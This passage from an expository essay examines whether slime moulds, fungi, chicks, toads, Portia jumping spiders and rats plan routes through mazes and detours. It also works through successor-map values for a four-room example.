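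The simulation predicted how the bias would change across all 16 layouts, which is better evidence that the cells weren't planning than a wrong turn is. A wrong turn alone doesn't show this, because a planner with no map might also follow the stronger scent into the side channel.

Tweedy and colleagues also designed two labyrinths with the same amount of dead-end space. One had short dead ends with few branches, and the other had long ones that branched heavily near their entrances. As predicted, a much larger share of cells passed the checkpoints in the first labyrinth, although people find that one harder to solve by eye. Difficulty for the cells depended on drainage, which has little to do with how hard a route is to trace. An experimenter who had used only mazes with short, plain dead ends could easily have concluded that the cells worked out the route in advance.

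### A slime mould that fills every branch

The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* is a single cell with millions of nuclei. It can spread over hundreds of square centimeters, and fluid streams back and forth through its network of tubes. Nakagaki, Yamada and Tóth (2000) reported in *Intelligence: Maze-solving by an amoeboid organism* that it finds the shortest path between two points in a labyrinth.

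*The role of noise in self-organized decision making* (Meyer, Ansorge and Nakagaki, 2017) describes how pieces of slime mould throughout the maze grew together until one cell filled every corridor. With oat flakes at the entrance and exit, the cell then withdrew until a single thick tube remained along the shortest route. *Path finding by tube morphogenesis in an amoeboid organism* (2001) adds that the parts in dead ends shrank first, and then all but one of the tubes along the remaining routes disappeared.

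A model by Atsushi Tero and colleagues explains the pruning by the flow in the tubes. The flow Q through a tube of length L is

Q = D × (difference in pressure between its ends) / L,

where D measures how easily the tube carries fluid and grows with the fourth power of its radius. The tube widens if it carries a lot of fluid and otherwise shrinks:

rate of change of D = f(Q) − δD,

where f rises with the flow and δ sets how fast an unused tube withers.

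Suppose two equally wide tubes, 2 and 3 cm long, connect the same two pieces of food. The shorter tube carries 60 percent of the flow. Meyer and colleagues use a version of f in which f(Q) = 1.2Q²/(0.2 + Q²), where Q is a tube's share of the flow. With this function and δ = 1, the shorter tube's share rises to 68 percent after the tubes first adjust to their shares and the flow redistributes. Further rounds raise it to 76 percent, then 83, until the longer tube disappears.

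The same equations predict that the slime mould will keep the longer tube if it starts out at least about 1.8 times as wide as the shorter one, because it then carries so much of the flow that the shorter tube shrinks away. Meyer and colleagues note that bright light thins tubes, so an experimenter could set the widths beforehand. A planner comparing the lengths of the two routes would still choose the shorter one.

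The slime mould compares routes, in a sense, but only routes that its body already occupies, and it doesn't predict anything about them. The trap test and the first-move-away test hardly apply to it, because it starts out spread throughout the maze rather than at a single point.

Nonliving systems can do something similar. Adamatzky (2016), in *Physical maze solvers. All twelve prototypes implement 1961 Lee algorithm*, reviewed maze solvers that used electric currents, chemical waves, spreading crystals and living cells. He proposed that they all first set up a gradient that reflects distance from the destination and then trace a path along it, which is the same idea as numbering squares outward from the target. *Maze solvers demystified and some other thoughts* (2017) argues that most of the prototypes use either the path of least resistance to a flow or the steepest gradient of an attractant.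 The pruning model belongs with those that use the path of least resistance.

*Thoughts from the forest floor* (Reid, 2023), a review of research on *Physarum*, describes a test of the slime mould in a maze with more than 32,000 possible routes. The slime mould sometimes found a shortest route but often built a longer one. When the experimenters changed the maze, it often withdrew completely and flowed through again, and this time it always built a shortest route. Without a stored plan, it had to explore the new layout with its body before it could solve it.

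### Steering by its own trail

*Physarum* can also travel as a whole toward distant food, and what a maze tests then depends on how its walls are built. Reid describes a circular labyrinth whose walls cut down through the agar, so the scent of food could spread only along the corridors. The slime mould followed the increasing scent and took the shortest path, which Reid does not find surprising. In other mazes, the walls are thin plastic sheets lying on top of the agar. The slime mould won't cross the dry plastic, but the scent passes underneath and can lead it into a dead end.

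Reid and colleagues built their U-shaped trap in this second way. The sheet was 5.2 cm across with arms 3.5 cm long, in a dish 8.6 cm wide, and sugar solution diffused beneath it. To confirm that slime moulds avoid old trails, they used a Y-shaped maze with identical food at the end of both arms. Of 40 slime moulds, 39 chose the arm without slime. When slime covered both arms, the slime moulds still entered them and showed no preference.

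Reid and colleagues let one slime mould crawl over the agar for 48 hours before testing another, so that the second one's own trail would be hidden. Most slime moulds failed to reach the sugar on this coated agar. On average, those tested on it spent almost ten times as long going over ground they had already covered as those on clean agar. The coating might have dulled their response to sugar, so the researchers repeated the comparison without the trap. One slime mould failed on each surface, and there was no clear difference in how long the others took. The trail therefore helped slime moulds get out of the trap, but they didn't need it to sense or reach food.

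In simulation, such a trail can make noisy gradient ascent much more successful. Hecht, Levine and colleagues (2011), in *"Self-Assisted" Amoeboid Navigation in Complex Environments*, put a model amoeba into a maze whose walls let the signal through. Without a repellent, it reached the target in 29.9 percent of about 250 runs, and never in two other arrangements. When it also released a repellent, success rose to 99 percent in the first maze and to 72 and 76 percent in the others. The benefit largely disappeared if the repellent diffused too quickly, because it no longer marked where the amoeba had been.

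Trail avoidance also works badly in some layouts. Reid describes a later study by Smith-Ferguson and colleagues, who compared clean and coated surfaces in several mazes. The trail helped in open mazes and in a simple labyrinth, but not in a more complex one with long dead ends. To leave a dead end, a slime mould had to cross its own slime, which it avoids, so it was slow to return to the correct route. A planner that remembered the way in could retrace it.

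### Fungal threads that keep their heading

Fungi explore by growing long threads called hyphae, which lengthen at the tip. In *Hierarchical Structure of the Program Used by Filamentous Fungi to Navigate*, Montiel-Rubies, Held and colleagues (2025) compared their earlier experiments on three species in tiny channels. They supplied plenty of nutrient everywhere so that the threads would respond to the walls and not to a food gradient. When an obstacle turned a thread aside, the thread usually returned to its earlier direction soon after passing it.

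A fungal thread growing east may meet a wall, slide north along it and turn east again at the end. The thread has kept only a direction, but if food lies to the east, its path looks like a detour toward a remembered target. In *Neurospora crassa*, a cluster of material at the growing tip keeps pointing in the original direction, and the cell's internal skeleton helps maintain it. Threads of a mutant with a defective skeleton turned back toward where they had started.

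This memory varies between species. Threads of *Neurospora* kept their heading over distances many tens of times their own width, although channels with sharp enough bends could turn them around. Threads of the root rot *Armillaria mellea* lost their heading after a few micrometers in a roundabout. An experimenter could distinguish a stored heading from a stored target by placing the only exit back toward the start, so that keeping the old heading leads away from the exit.

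Two of the species also got through a larger maze with 22 mm of channels and a single correct path of 4.5 mm. Their threads branch when they hit obstacles, so they can try several channels at once. Montiel-Rubies and colleagues found no sign of overall coordination and attributed the success to many local solutions.

Some threads turned toward a narrow opening before they touched the wall around it. The reason isn't known, but a growing tip makes the fluid around it more acidic, and nearby walls would change how the acid spreads. If the thread responds to that change, it is steering by a gradient it made itself, as the amoebas do. Experimenters could test this by adding a buffer that keeps the acidity constant.

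### Whether to call it cognition

Nakagaki and colleagues wrote that the maze result implied "a primitive intelligence" in cellular material. Slime mould experts found it "far from remarkable", according to NPR's *Slime Mould Smarts* (2000). Robert Insall, who worked on the amoeba study with Tweedy, similarly said that the cells "know which branch of the maze leads to a dead-end", as ScienceAlert reported. Based on the mirage mazes, a more exact description is that the cells turn toward the side from which attractant arrives faster.

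Reid defends the broader use of "cognition", arguing that organisms without brains also need to detect, store and use information, and that complex cognition must have evolved from simpler forms. *On Having No Head* likewise treats the slime mould's path-finding as decision-making and computation. But Adamatzky's list of maze solvers includes electric currents, which few people would call cognitive, so solving a maze is poor evidence of cognition under any definition.

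Other experiments provide better evidence. Reid describes slime moulds that slowed down when exposed to short spells of cold, dry air at regular intervals. After three spells, they slowed down when the fourth was due, even though it never came. Slime moulds also gradually stopped avoiding a bridge coated with bitter quinine, while still avoiding one with caffeine. These are signs of memory and, in the first case, of something like prediction. But anticipating a change in the air didn't require the slime moulds to compare the results of different moves.

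## Detour experiments with animals

Wolfgang Köhler opened *The Mentality of Apes* by observing that animals that find food by sight go straight toward something they want when they notice it, unless something is in the way. He assumed that they need no experience to do this. A detour that begins with a move away from visible food goes against this tendency, so Köhler used such detours to look for routes worked out beforehand.

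Köhler put food behind wire fences and watched chimpanzees, dogs and chickens try to reach it. The chimpanzees and dogs usually went around. The chickens often kept trying to get through the wire, though some did better than others. Köhler argued that an animal that has really solved the problem goes from the start to the food in one continuous path, while an animal that succeeds by chance zigzags in front of the fence and moves smoothly only after it has seen the food from past the end of the fence. The shape of the path would distinguish noisy ascent from planning, but not spreading-field ascent or a practiced fixed route, which also produce one smooth path.

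Kabadayi and colleagues count at least 127 detour studies on at least 96 species. They divide the studies by what the animal can see on the way. In some, the goal stays visible behind the barrier throughout, so an animal that has wandered to the end of the barrier can finish by heading for what it sees. In others, the animal sees the goal at the start but loses sight of it as it moves, so it needs some kind of memory to finish, though it may only have to remember a turn.

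### Animals that cannot turn away from food

Failure is hard to interpret when the goal stays visible. Cats, dogs, chickens, mice and human infants have all done better with opaque barriers than with nearly identical transparent ones. Many researchers conclude that the animal knows the way around but can't resist going straight for a reward it can see. They call the ability to hold back such a response inhibitory control, and often use detour tests to measure that ability rather than to measure planning.

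In *Detour Behavior of Mice Trained with Transparent, Semitransparent and Opaque Barriers*, Juszczak and Miller (2016) taught mice to swim to a platform in a shallow pool, then put a V-shaped barrier in front of it that was clear, striped or completely white, depending on the group. All the groups took longer to reach the platform than they had without a barrier, and the clear barrier was the hardest. The mice had just practiced swimming straight to the platform, which probably made the direct approach harder to give up. A clear barrier also makes sight and touch conflict, which animals rarely experience in nature, so inexperience may explain part of the difficulty.

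Better performance with an opaque barrier doesn't show that the animal knew the way around, because hiding the goal weakens or removes the signal that traps a greedy climber. Suppose two animals know nothing about detours and eventually wander away from the middle of the barrier. If the one behind the opaque barrier has a 50 percent chance of leaving in any minute, it leaves after 2 minutes on average. If the other can see the food and this cuts its chance to 10 percent, it takes 10 minutes on average. An observer could wrongly conclude that the second animal knew the route but failed to use it.

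Some researchers teach the animal the solution before testing it. In the cylinder task, an animal learns to take food out of the open end of an opaque tube, and then gets a transparent one. If it bumps into the side of the transparent tube, it has failed to use the response it learned. In a comparison of 36 species, great apes did best, and three species from the crow family later matched them despite having much smaller brains. But an animal can pass without planning, because it already learned the response in training.

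Brain damage can also affect performance on transparent barriers in different ways. Kabadayi and colleagues describe marmosets with damage to the orbitofrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, that had trouble reaching around a transparent box until they had trained for a long time with an opaque one. Marmosets with damage to the lateral prefrontal cortex had trouble applying what they had learned on the opaque box to the transparent one. An animal may fail because it can't hold back or because it doesn't recognize a familiar problem, and neither failure shows that it can't plan.

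An animal can also succeed at a detour without planning. Dogs and goats find it easier to get out of a V-shaped barrier than to get into one, whereas on the grid the inside of the pocket was the hard place to start. Kabadayi and colleagues suggest that dogs avoid cramped spaces, which would make them leave a pocket whatever lay beyond it. To use the trap test with dogs, an experimenter would need a trap that doesn't feel cramped, such as a very wide pocket.

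### First trials and practice

An animal can make many attempts in a single trial. Clark Hull's account, in which each bump weakens the tendency to go straight, can therefore explain success at the end of a long first trial as well as gradual improvement over many trials. As on the grid, the best evidence of planning is the choice an animal makes before it has touched anything. Some experimenters also offer several ways out, only some of them correct, because an animal that gives up and wanders away from a simple fence will often reach the end of the fence by chance.

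A result from chicks is harder to explain with Hull's account. Regolin (1999), in *Long-term memory for a spatial task in young chicks*, found that chicks that had made a detour once were faster when tested again, even 24 hours later. Chicks that had failed to make the detour within 10 minutes took as long the next day as chicks that had never seen the apparatus. If failed attempts weaken the tendency to go straight toward the goal, these chicks should have improved too. They had also had plenty of time to get used to the apparatus, so reduced fear doesn't easily explain the difference. A stimulus-response theory can still explain it by attributing most of the learning to reward, since only the successful chicks reached the goal.

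Practice can also turn a detour into a fixed route. Over a century ago, Edward Thorndike found that chickens that had used a detour 75 to 80 times tended to ignore a shortcut when he opened one. Dogs also tend to keep to a practiced detour. An experimenter can open a shortcut to test whether an animal that detours well is still choosing its route, though an animal that plans would also keep to the detour if it hadn't noticed the opening.

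### Chicks that lose sight of the goal

In *Perceptual and motivational aspects of detour behaviour in young chicks*, Regolin (1994) used cagemates as the goal and found that chicks took longer to get around vertical bars than horizontal ones that hid the goal equally well. Chicks did well when the barrier hid most of the goal and the goal was far away. But they may have heard or smelled their companions, so the experiment couldn't rule out that they were following a signal.

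Regolin and colleagues solved this problem in the four-compartment box, which researchers later used to test robots, by using a silent red cylinder on which the chicks had imprinted. They tested 25 chicks for up to 10 minutes each. Five never left the corridor. Of the other 20, 18 entered a compartment on the side toward the cylinder. Chance alone would produce a result at least this strong about once in 5,000 times.

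Although the corridor was only 27 cm long, female chicks took an average of 261 seconds to leave it and males 423. According to Regolin and colleagues, finding the openings depended largely on moving about in a strange place. The chicks had to turn their backs on the goal to get out, but their slow exits give no evidence that they had worked out how to leave. The evidence comes from the turn they made after leaving the corridor, so the experiment tests memory better than it tests a first move away from the goal.

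In a second experiment, ten chicks made six trips each and entered a wrong compartment on only 8 of 60 visits. Most used the correct compartment on the left on some trips and the one on the right on others, so they hadn't simply learned to turn one way. Regolin and colleagues acknowledged that the chicks might only have been repeating their last turn, but argued that even this implies some idea that the goal still exists. The robots had no built-in way to remember a goal, so their success in the same box counts against that argument.

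How chicks searched also depended on what they were looking for. In *Detour Behaviour in the domestic chick* (Regolin and Zanforlin, 1995), objects disappeared behind one of two screens. Chicks searched at random for a mealworm but not for a red ball on which they had imprinted. With a cagemate present, they could use the direction in which the mealworm had moved. The random search therefore seems to have come from fear of a new place rather than an inability to remember the worm.

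In one detour test, octopuses see food, enter an opaque corridor and must pick one of two exits. They choose correctly about three times in four. Guessing would be right half the time, but following one wall of the corridor might also lead them to the correct exit.

### Toads and the second fence

Collett (1982), in *Do Toads Plan Routes?*, designed a detour in which following a local rule would lead to a poor choice. He tested about 15 green toads, with mealworms placed behind fences of upright rods. Most conditions involved about 10 toads and 50 to 100 trials.

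Collett placed mealworms either 10 or 22 cm behind a fence and added opaque screens that hid the worms once the toad had set off. At the end of the first leg of the detour, the toads turned roughly toward the worms, and they aimed farther behind the fence when the worms were farther away. They must have taken in the distance before leaving and remembered it.

Collett then tested whether toads could use such information to find an open route. When a single 20 cm fence had a gap about 6 cm wide, they headed for the gap in 90 percent of trials. When he put an unbroken second fence behind the first, they still headed for the gap about half the time, although the second fence blocked the way to the worms. With no gap in either fence, they usually went around both.

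He made the mistake worse by joining the ends of the two fences, so that a toad that entered the gap could only go back the way it had come. The toads chose the gap as often as before.

Poor eyesight doesn't explain the error. The toads detected gaps in the rear fence and headed for the front gap less often when the worms were farther behind the rear fence. When Collett imitated the double fence with a single fence whose rods varied in thickness and spacing, the toads did not treat the change in spacing as a gap.

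He concluded that a toad adds up its reactions to separate features, such as a gap's width and its distance from the prey, and takes the most attractive opening. The earlier model of frogs at a fence uses the same kind of sum. A planner that looked ahead only as far as the front fence would also enter the gap, but the rear fence wouldn't affect its choice. Adding the rear fence cut the toads' approaches to the gap from 90 percent to about half. A sum fits this result better, because the rear fence counts against the gap without ruling it out.

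### A spider that chooses between two routes

*Portia* is a genus of tropical jumping spiders that hunt other spiders, often in the prey's own webs. Their two large forward-facing eyes let them see fine detail. In the wild, the Australian species *Portia fimbriata* sometimes takes detours more than a meter long, though an adult female's body is only about 1 cm long.

An earlier explanation of such detours was that a jumping spider heads for objects likely to bring it closer to its prey. *Araneophagic jumping spiders discriminate between detour routes* (Tarsitano and Jackson, 1997) describes an apparatus in which this strategy would often fail. A jumping spider started on top of a cylinder 25 cm high. Two bent aluminium rods stood around the cylinder, each rising from the floor and leading through several turns to a dish. One dish held a dead spider as a lure. To reach it, the jumping spider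 had to climb down, cross the floor and climb the correct rod.

The spider could see the lure from the cylinder, but the dish's rim hid it when the spider was on the floor or the first part of the rod. Tarsitano and Jackson sprayed the lure with adhesive to remove its smell, so the spiders could not follow a scent gradient. They wiped the apparatus with acetone between tests so that no spider could follow an earlier one's trail. They also raised the spiders in the laboratory and tested each one only once, so none could use a route it had learned.

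Three basic arrangements, their mirror images and two lure positions gave 12 set-ups. Some correct routes began on the far side of the cylinder, about 180 degrees from the lure. On others, the spider had to pass the base of the wrong rod first. The rods were 86 to 140 cm long.

Tarsitano and Jackson tested 624 spiders and recorded which rod each touched first. They compared choices within six pairs of set-ups that differed only in where the lure was. In five pairs, the spiders chose the correct rod significantly more often than the wrong one. The sixth pair had too few choices for a clear result.

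Most spiders touched neither rod. This depended partly on the time of day, with only 5 of 64 choosing a rod between 11 a.m. and 3 p.m. The share of spiders that chose also varied between set-ups, but the share of their choices that were correct did not differ detectably. Tarsitano and Jackson suggested that a spider sets out only when it is sufficiently confident of the route. Because most spiders made no choice, the experiment measures the accuracy of those that chose, not how often a hungry *Portia* will find its way.

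The spiders' behavior after a wrong choice is harder to explain. Almost half of those on the wrong rod gave up at the top of its first upright section. Spiders on the correct rod gave up there much less often, although neither group could see the lure. A spider that remembered only "walk toward that pole" would have no reason to act differently on the two poles after climbing them. The spiders on the wrong rod may have remembered roughly where the lure was, looked along the rod again and found that it didn't lead there. Tarsitano and Jackson left the question open.

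Tarsitano and Jackson also tested whether the spiders followed a simple rule based on whether a route led toward or away from the lure, passed the wrong rod or ran clockwise. None of these factors explained which set-ups the spiders attempted. Greedy ascent toward the visible lure fails on routes that begin on the far side. Boundary following could not work either, because the apparatus had no wall between the spider and the lure. For the same reason, Tarsitano and Jackson were cautious about comparing their spiders with animals that go around a barrier.

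### Other spiders and longer memories

Fiona Cross and Robert Jackson published a stricter test in 2016. They stood the apparatus in a pan of water, which *Portia* avoids, and removed the lures as soon as the spider left its tower. *Arthropod Intelligence?* (Cross, Carvell and colleagues, 2020) reports that 251 spiders chose the path that had led to prey and 15 chose the path that had led to pieces of leaf. The study covered 15 species of spider-eating jumping spiders, and correct choices were significantly more common than incorrect ones in every species, according to *Humans, fish, spiders and bees inherited working memory and attention*.

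Other jumping spiders do less well. In *Distance assessment of detours by jumping spiders*, Aguilar-Arguello, Gerhard and Nelson (2020) offered two New Zealand species two short routes and two long ones. One route of each length led to a dead fly, which the spider could no longer see once it left its platform. Of 53 *Trite planiceps*, 44 took a short route, but 20 of those took the one without a fly. The 63 *Marpissa marina* showed no clear preference. *Trite* seems to have compared something about the routes, or perhaps just preferred shorter rods, without connecting its choice to the prey. A preference for short routes therefore does not by itself show that an animal plans how to reach a target.

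During a detour, *Portia* also remembers more about its prey than their direction. In one experiment that Cross and colleagues describe, *Portia africana* saw a certain number of prey from the top of one tower and then made a detour to a second. The prey were out of sight only while the spider climbed the second tower, near the end of the detour. The spider saw them again from the top, up to 21 minutes after it had looked from the first tower. Spiders were less likely to finish the journey if the number had changed between one and two, or between two and three. They did not respond clearly to a change from three to four or six. The experiment doesn't show how the spider chose its route, because an animal could remember its prey in detail and still pick the way there by a simple rule.

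### Whether a detour is needed

In the wild, *Portia* often has to decide whether to take a detour. Cross and Jackson (2019), in *Portia's capacity to decide whether a detour is necessary*, tested this with *Portia africana* on a platform surrounded by water. A winding walkway always led to the prey, but the spider had to move away from the prey to reach it. In half of the counted trials, a causeway also led straight across the water.

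| What the spider saw | Went to the front edge | Went to the walkway | Left by the exit wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prey, with causeway | 49 | 11 | 9 |
| Prey, no causeway | 22 | 38 | 12 |
| Leaf pieces, with causeway | 15 | 0 | 9 |
| Leaf pieces, no causeway | 4 | 0 | 21 |

Most spiders that had seen prey took the direct causeway from the front edge when it was there and the detour when it wasn't. A wall hid the prey once the spiders left the tower. None of the spiders that had seen leaves took the walkway, so those that had seen prey were not simply drawn to a dry path.

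This is good evidence that both the prey and the causeway affected the choice, but weaker evidence that the spiders traced the walkway to its end. The only walkway always led to the prey, so a spider could do well with the rule "if you saw prey, take the dry path that leaves most nearly toward it", without checking where the path went. Adding a walkway that led nowhere would exclude this rule. Of the 38 spiders that chose the walkway when there was no causeway, only 12 completed it under the experiment's criteria, so the first choice provides most of the evidence.

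Cross and Jackson also counted only spiders that had looked at the important parts of the scene for at least 4 minutes and then went directly to one of the exits. These criteria excluded spiders that might have changed their minds on the platform, but they also limit the results to careful spiders, much as Tarsitano and Jackson's results are limited to willing ones.

Whether *Portia* takes a detour can also depend on its prey. Cross and Jackson describe another experiment in which *Portia* hunted spitting spiders, which can shoot sticky gum at an attacker. *Portia* usually approached them from behind but went straight toward females carrying eggs, which have to drop the eggs before they can spit. Both routes were always open, so nothing forced *Portia* to take the detour. It may have predicted the danger, or it may have evolved separate responses to spiders with and without eggs.

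### What the spider does before it leaves

Before setting off, *Portia* scans the scene by turning from side to side and pointing its large eyes at one part after another. In 1999 Michael Tarsitano and Richard Andrew recorded where spiders of another species, *Portia labiata*, were looking, and traced their choice of route to this scanning. Tarsitano later wrote that *Portia* plans the first stage of its detour by scanning the possible route. In that later work, cited by Aguilar-Arguello and colleagues, 19 spiders went to the side they had faced just before leaving and 7 went to the other side. The spiders therefore seem to choose largely before they start walking, but researchers disagree about whether scanning amounts to planning.

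The spider could be following a feedback rule with its eyes. Suppose it looks first at the prey, then moves its gaze along a connected rod or edge. If the edge ends in midair, the spider looks back at the prey and tries another edge. If its gaze reaches the ground, it remembers that direction and walks there. This is boundary following with the eyes instead of the body. Under this rule, what the spider sees at each moment determines where it looks next, and it doesn't predict any later state.

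Such a rule would work on all 12 of Tarsitano and Jackson's set-ups, whether the correct rod began behind the spider, ran clockwise or stood beyond the wrong one, because only one rod led from the lure to the floor. They searched for a simple rule about the direction of the walk, so they could easily have missed a simple rule for looking. Louise Barrett and others have argued that *Portia* makes up for a small brain with rules of this kind. Cross and Jackson answer that *Portia* also appears to plan in other parts of its hunting, and that the evidence taken together doesn't fit simple rules. They also reject the idea, which they attribute to Japyassú and Laland's *Extended spider cognition* (2017), that a spider can rely on things outside its brain instead of an internal representation.

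Scanning could also be a visual search. As the spider's gaze moves down the rod, it follows the spider's later walking route in reverse. If the spider sees a gap, it can reject that route without taking a step, whereas a robot using Bug1 would have to go there and touch the obstacle. Planning algorithms often work backward from the goal too. If the spider examines both rods and remembers the result for each, it is comparing two courses of action before choosing one, which is very close to planning as defined here.

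The two accounts predict mostly the same visible behavior, but they differ in what the spider has to store. A spider following the eye rule needs an unbroken line and stores only the direction of the line's end. A spider that searches can remember separate parts of the scene and join them.

### Showing the route in two halves

An experiment could distinguish between the accounts by never letting the spider see a whole route at once. Suppose two rods rise from poles on the floor, one at the front and one at the back, and each leads to a different junction, left or right. A second pair of rods connects one junction to prey and the other to an empty dish. The experimenter can swap the connections within each pair, which gives four arrangements.

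| Lower half: the left junction connects to | Upper half: the prey connects to | Correct pole |
|---|---|---|
| Front pole | Left junction | Front |
| Front pole | Right junction | Back |
| Back pole | Left junction | Back |
| Back pole | Right junction | Front |

The spider first sees only the lower half, from the poles to the junctions. A screen then hides the lower half, and another lifts to show the upper half with the prey. Before the spider leaves, the experimenter hides everything except the bases of the two poles.

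The spider can't identify the correct pole from either view alone. After seeing the lower half, it can't know which junction matters. When it sees the prey, it can follow the rod only as far as a junction. A spider using the eye rule would therefore do no better than guessing, while one that combines the two views would choose correctly in all four arrangements. If 24 spiders each took one test, guessing would produce 20 or more correct choices only about once in 1,300 experiments.

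The order matters because if the spider saw the upper half first, it could keep its gaze on the correct junction while the screens changed and then continue down the lower rod. It would then succeed by following the eye rule, without joining the two halves in memory.

Failure would be harder to interpret, since *Portia* might be able to plan with the whole scene in view but not remember half of it. A control group could see both halves together for the same length of time, with the same parts then hidden before the spiders set off. If only the control group did well, the spiders would depend on a continuous view, as the eye rule predicts. Success with separate views would show that the spider combined the two halves but not how, since a spreading field in memory, like the one in Reid and Staddon's model animal, could also explain it.

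A different test could use the spider's ability to jump. Gilbert and Perkins point out in *Spatial cognition in jumping spiders* that a hunting spider often needs to reach a place from which it can jump, not the prey itself. An experimenter could run one rod from the floor to the prey, with a clearly visible stretch too slippery to climb, and a second, separate rod to within jumping distance of the prey. A spider that only follows connected lines with its eyes would choose the slippery rod. Taking the second rod on the first trial would suggest that the spider had accounted for the jump across the gap, but it might simply prefer rods that end near prey. To check this, in half of the trials the second rod should end equally near the prey but behind a pane of glass that the spider has already learned to recognize as a barrier.

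## Experiments that alter the maze or move the goal after learning

An animal that has practiced a maze may run it well from habit, so psychologists often let animals or people learn a maze first and then change it. Altering the walls gives a new-layout test, and moving the goal without a visible sign gives an unsensed-target test.

### A block on a shared path

In 1930 the psychologists Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik gave rats three raised paths from a starting point to food. Path 1 was the shortest. Path 2 looped out to one side and rejoined path 1 partway along. Path 3 was the longest and joined the others just before the food. The rats learned to prefer path 1, then path 2, then path 3.

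```
          food
           |
           +-----------+
           |           |
        block B        |
           |           |
     +-----+           |
     |     |           |
     |  block A        |
     |     |           |
  path 2  path 1     path 3
     |     |           |
     +-----+-----------+
           |
         start
```

When a block at A closed path 1, the rats turned back and took path 2, which comes out beyond the block. Tolman and Honzik then put the block at B, on the stretch that paths 1 and 2 share. Most of the rats now skipped path 2 and took path 3, as a rat would if it worked out where path 2 leads. A rat that simply tried the paths in order of preference would have taken path 2 next and run into the same block.

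A successor map learned before the change also favors path 2, because the rat hasn't walked that path since it found the block.

The rats' choice has simpler explanations. The paths had no walls, so a rat back at the start might have seen the block and traced path 2 to it by eye, as *Portia* may do with rods. In 1937 Z. Y. Kuo asked whether such rats showed insight or only "forced movement". Paths 2 and 3 leave on opposite sides, and a rat returning from B has run farther than one returning from A, so the extra distance might affect which way it turns. To check this, an experimenter could train a second group on a maze where path 2 rejoins path 1 beyond B. The block and the run back would be the same, but path 2 would now be the right choice.

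In a related experiment, Tolman, Ritchie and Kalish (1946) trained rats to cross a round table and follow a single winding path to food. They then blocked that path and opened 18 new ones radiating from the table. About 36 percent of the rats took the path that pointed almost straight at the food's location, compared with the 6 percent expected by chance. Kim (2022), in *A historical examination of the evidence for cognitive maps*, reports that several later studies failed to replicate this result, and that psychology textbooks don't seem to mention those failures. The original maze also had a lamp near the food, which the rats could have used as a beacon. Even without a lamp, a rat needs only a remembered direction to choose this shortcut, so greedy ascent toward a remembered location would pass the test without planning.

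### Learning a maze before there is food in it

To pass either test by planning, an animal has to learn more about a maze than which turns have led to food. Tolman and Honzik tested for such learning in another 1930 experiment. Rats ran a maze once a day. One group always found food at the end, another never did, and a third found it only from day 11. According to Macmillan's *Latent learning of a maze*, the third group did as well on day 12 as the rats that had found food every day. Ormrod (2008) adds that the third group then overtook them. Psychologists call this latent learning, because what the rats had learned didn't show until food gave them a reason to use it.

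A rule that only strengthens rewarded turns would have had few turns to strengthen during the ten days without food in the maze. But food may not have been the only reward. Ormrod notes that the rats that got no food there also improved somewhat, perhaps because they liked getting out of the maze.

How the rats explored also affected their later learning. *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations* (Menezes, Zeng and Cheng, 2026) describes an experiment by Karn and Munn in which some rats explored until they reached the place where food would later be, while others explored for equally long but left the maze from wherever they happened to be. The first group later learned faster than the second, and the second learned faster than rats new to the maze.

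A planner that stores only which places connect should benefit about equally from exploration that ends at the future food place and exploration that doesn't, if both cover the whole maze. A successor map stores where journeys tend to lead, so trips that end at the future food place produce more useful predictions. Menezes and colleagues gave simulated agents with successor maps 50 trials without reward and then 50 with it. Exploration that ended at the future goal helped these agents more than random or misdirected exploration did. The similarity between the agents' results and the rats' supports a successor map in rats, though the rats may also have grown used to stopping at the goal.

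Experience with a goal in the wrong place can eventually help a rat find the right one. Menezes and colleagues describe a study in which Sutherland and Linggard placed some rats on a platform in the wrong part of a pool before having them search for a hidden platform elsewhere. At first these rats took longer to find it than rats new to the pool, but they soon became faster. They seem to have learned the pool's layout and the goal's location separately, so they had to relearn only the location.

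### Showing an animal the food's new place or value

Other psychologists showed rats directly where the food was. *Comparative cognition in the 1930s* (Dewsbury, 2000) describes a test in which Norman Maier connected three tables with a raised pathway. He let rats explore the tables and pathway, fed them on one table, and then put them on another. They returned to the table with the food. John Shepard, Maier's teacher, ran a similar test with four alleys, 11 to 17 feet long, that led from a central area to four boxes. After exploring the alleys and finding food in one box, the rats went to that box.

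Maier called this "reasoning", meaning the combining of experiences that had occurred separately. Wolfe and Spragg repeated the work and concluded that ordinary learning explained the results. A successor map would be enough to solve the three-table task, because the rats had already explored the pathway.

Another of Maier's experiments is harder to explain this way. His rats first learned to climb down from a table to reach other parts of a room. He then guided them up a ladder and along a raised pathway to food on a screened-off corner of the same table. When he put them on the table on the other side of the screen from the food, they had to climb down, cross the floor and go up the ladder to reach it. The smell of the food would, if anything, have kept them at the screen. If the guided trip was their first to that corner, a successor map wouldn't yet have connected the table to the food,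 because the rats had not climbed down from the table since learning where the ladder led.

An experimenter can also change the food's value instead of its location. In *Planning, Memory, and Decision Making*, Seed, Clayton and colleagues give two criteria for goal-directed behavior. The animal must adjust at once when the goal's value changes, even before it has experienced the new result of its action. It must also adjust when the action stops producing the result.

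In 1982 Christopher Adams trained rats to press a lever for sugar pellets, then made some of them ill after they ate the pellets. He tested them at the lever without giving any pellets, so that they couldn't learn during the test that pressing now produced something unpleasant. The illness reduced pressing in rats that had made 100 rewarded presses but made little difference in rats that had made 500, apparently because practice had turned the action into a habit. The rats with less training met the criterion about value, but an agent with a successor map would meet it too.

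### Why a successor map handles a moved reward but not a moved wall

A small example shows the difference. Four rooms, A, B, C and D, stand in a row, with one-way doors from each to the next. There is a meal worth 10 in D, and the agent has often walked from A to D. Each step of delay multiplies the worth of a reward by γ = 0.9. As *Reward Bases* explains, the successor map adds up where the agent expects to be now, after one step, after two steps and so on:

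M = I + γT + γ²T² + …,

where I stands for the present place and T holds the chance of each one-step move. For the four rooms this gives

```
              to A    to B    to C    to D
from A         1      0.9     0.81    0.729
from B         0      1       0.9     0.81
from C         0      0       1       0.9
from D         0      0       0       1
```

The value of a room is V(s) = Σ M(s, s′) × R(s′). With the meal in D, V(A) is 0.729 × 10 = 7.29. If someone tells the agent that the meal is now in C, the agent changes two entries in R, and every value is immediately correct. For example, V(A) becomes 0.81 × 10 = 8.1.

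The experimenter then puts the meal back in D, locks the door between C and D, and places the agent in C, where it tries the door and fails. The agent corrects the row for C, but the rows for A and B still contain the old trips to D.

| | V(A) | V(B) | V(C) | V(D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meal in D | 7.29 | 8.1 | 9 | 10 |
| Meal moved to C | 8.1 | 9 | 10 | 0 |
| Door locked, values from the old map | 7.29 | 8.1 | 0 | 10 |
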